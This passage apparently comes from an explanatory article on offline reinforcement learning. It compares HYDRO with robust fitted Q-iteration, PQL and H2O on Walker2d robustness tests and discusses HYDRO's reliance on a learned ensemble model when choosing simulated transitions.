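|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust fitted Q-iteration | All records | 5,332 | 4,866 | 3,150 |
| Robust fitted Q-iteration | 10% of records | 4,016 | 4,264 | 3,062 |
| PQL | 10% of records | 3,644 | 3,508 | 2,865 |
| H2O | 10%, simulator with several changes | 2,814 | 2,974 | 1,043 |
| HYDRO | 10%, simulator with one change | 4,781 | 4,399 | 3,273 |
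| HYDRO | 10%, simulator with several changes | 4,456 | 4,480 | 3,225 |

In the joint-stiffness test, robust fitted Q-iteration scored 1,316 points lower with 10% of the records than with all of them. HYDRO recovered 765 of those points with the more accurate simulator and 440 with the less accurate one. Its gains in the other two tests were between 3% and 7%. Under changed gravity, training on the full dataset was hardly better than training on a tenth of it, so there was little loss to recover.

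HYDRO's largest gain over robust fitted Q-iteration was about 36%, on another Walker2d task, with altered stiffness in the foot joint. HYDRO's return was 2,790, and robust fitted Q-iteration's was 2,056. But PQL, which uses no simulator and has no robust objective, reached 2,710 on the same task, so most of that gain is due to robust fitted Q-iteration's low score.

Removing either stage of the selection made the policies noticeably less robust. The supporting theorem is less informative about the selection, because its error bound depends on the largest gap over all state-action pairs, which choosing better samples does not change.

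HYDRO assumes less about the simulator than the other methods, since it needs only some useful transitions and discards the rest. Its main limitation, according to Le Pham Van and colleagues, is its heavy dependence on the learned model of the target system. Both stages use that model, which is learned from the same scarce records that the simulator is meant to supplement. Because the threshold is relative, an ensemble that understates all its errors by the same factor would keep the same transitions. But the ensemble must still rank the errors correctly, and *The Intervention Gap* found that this ranking can break down far from the training data.

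The first stage also limits where the simulator can help. If the records contain no sharp turns, the ensemble members will probably disagree about them, and HYDRO will discard the simulated sharp turns even if they are accurate. A looser threshold would keep them, but without a reliable estimate of how the real robot makes such turns, HYDRO could not reliably separate accurate simulated turns from inaccurate ones.
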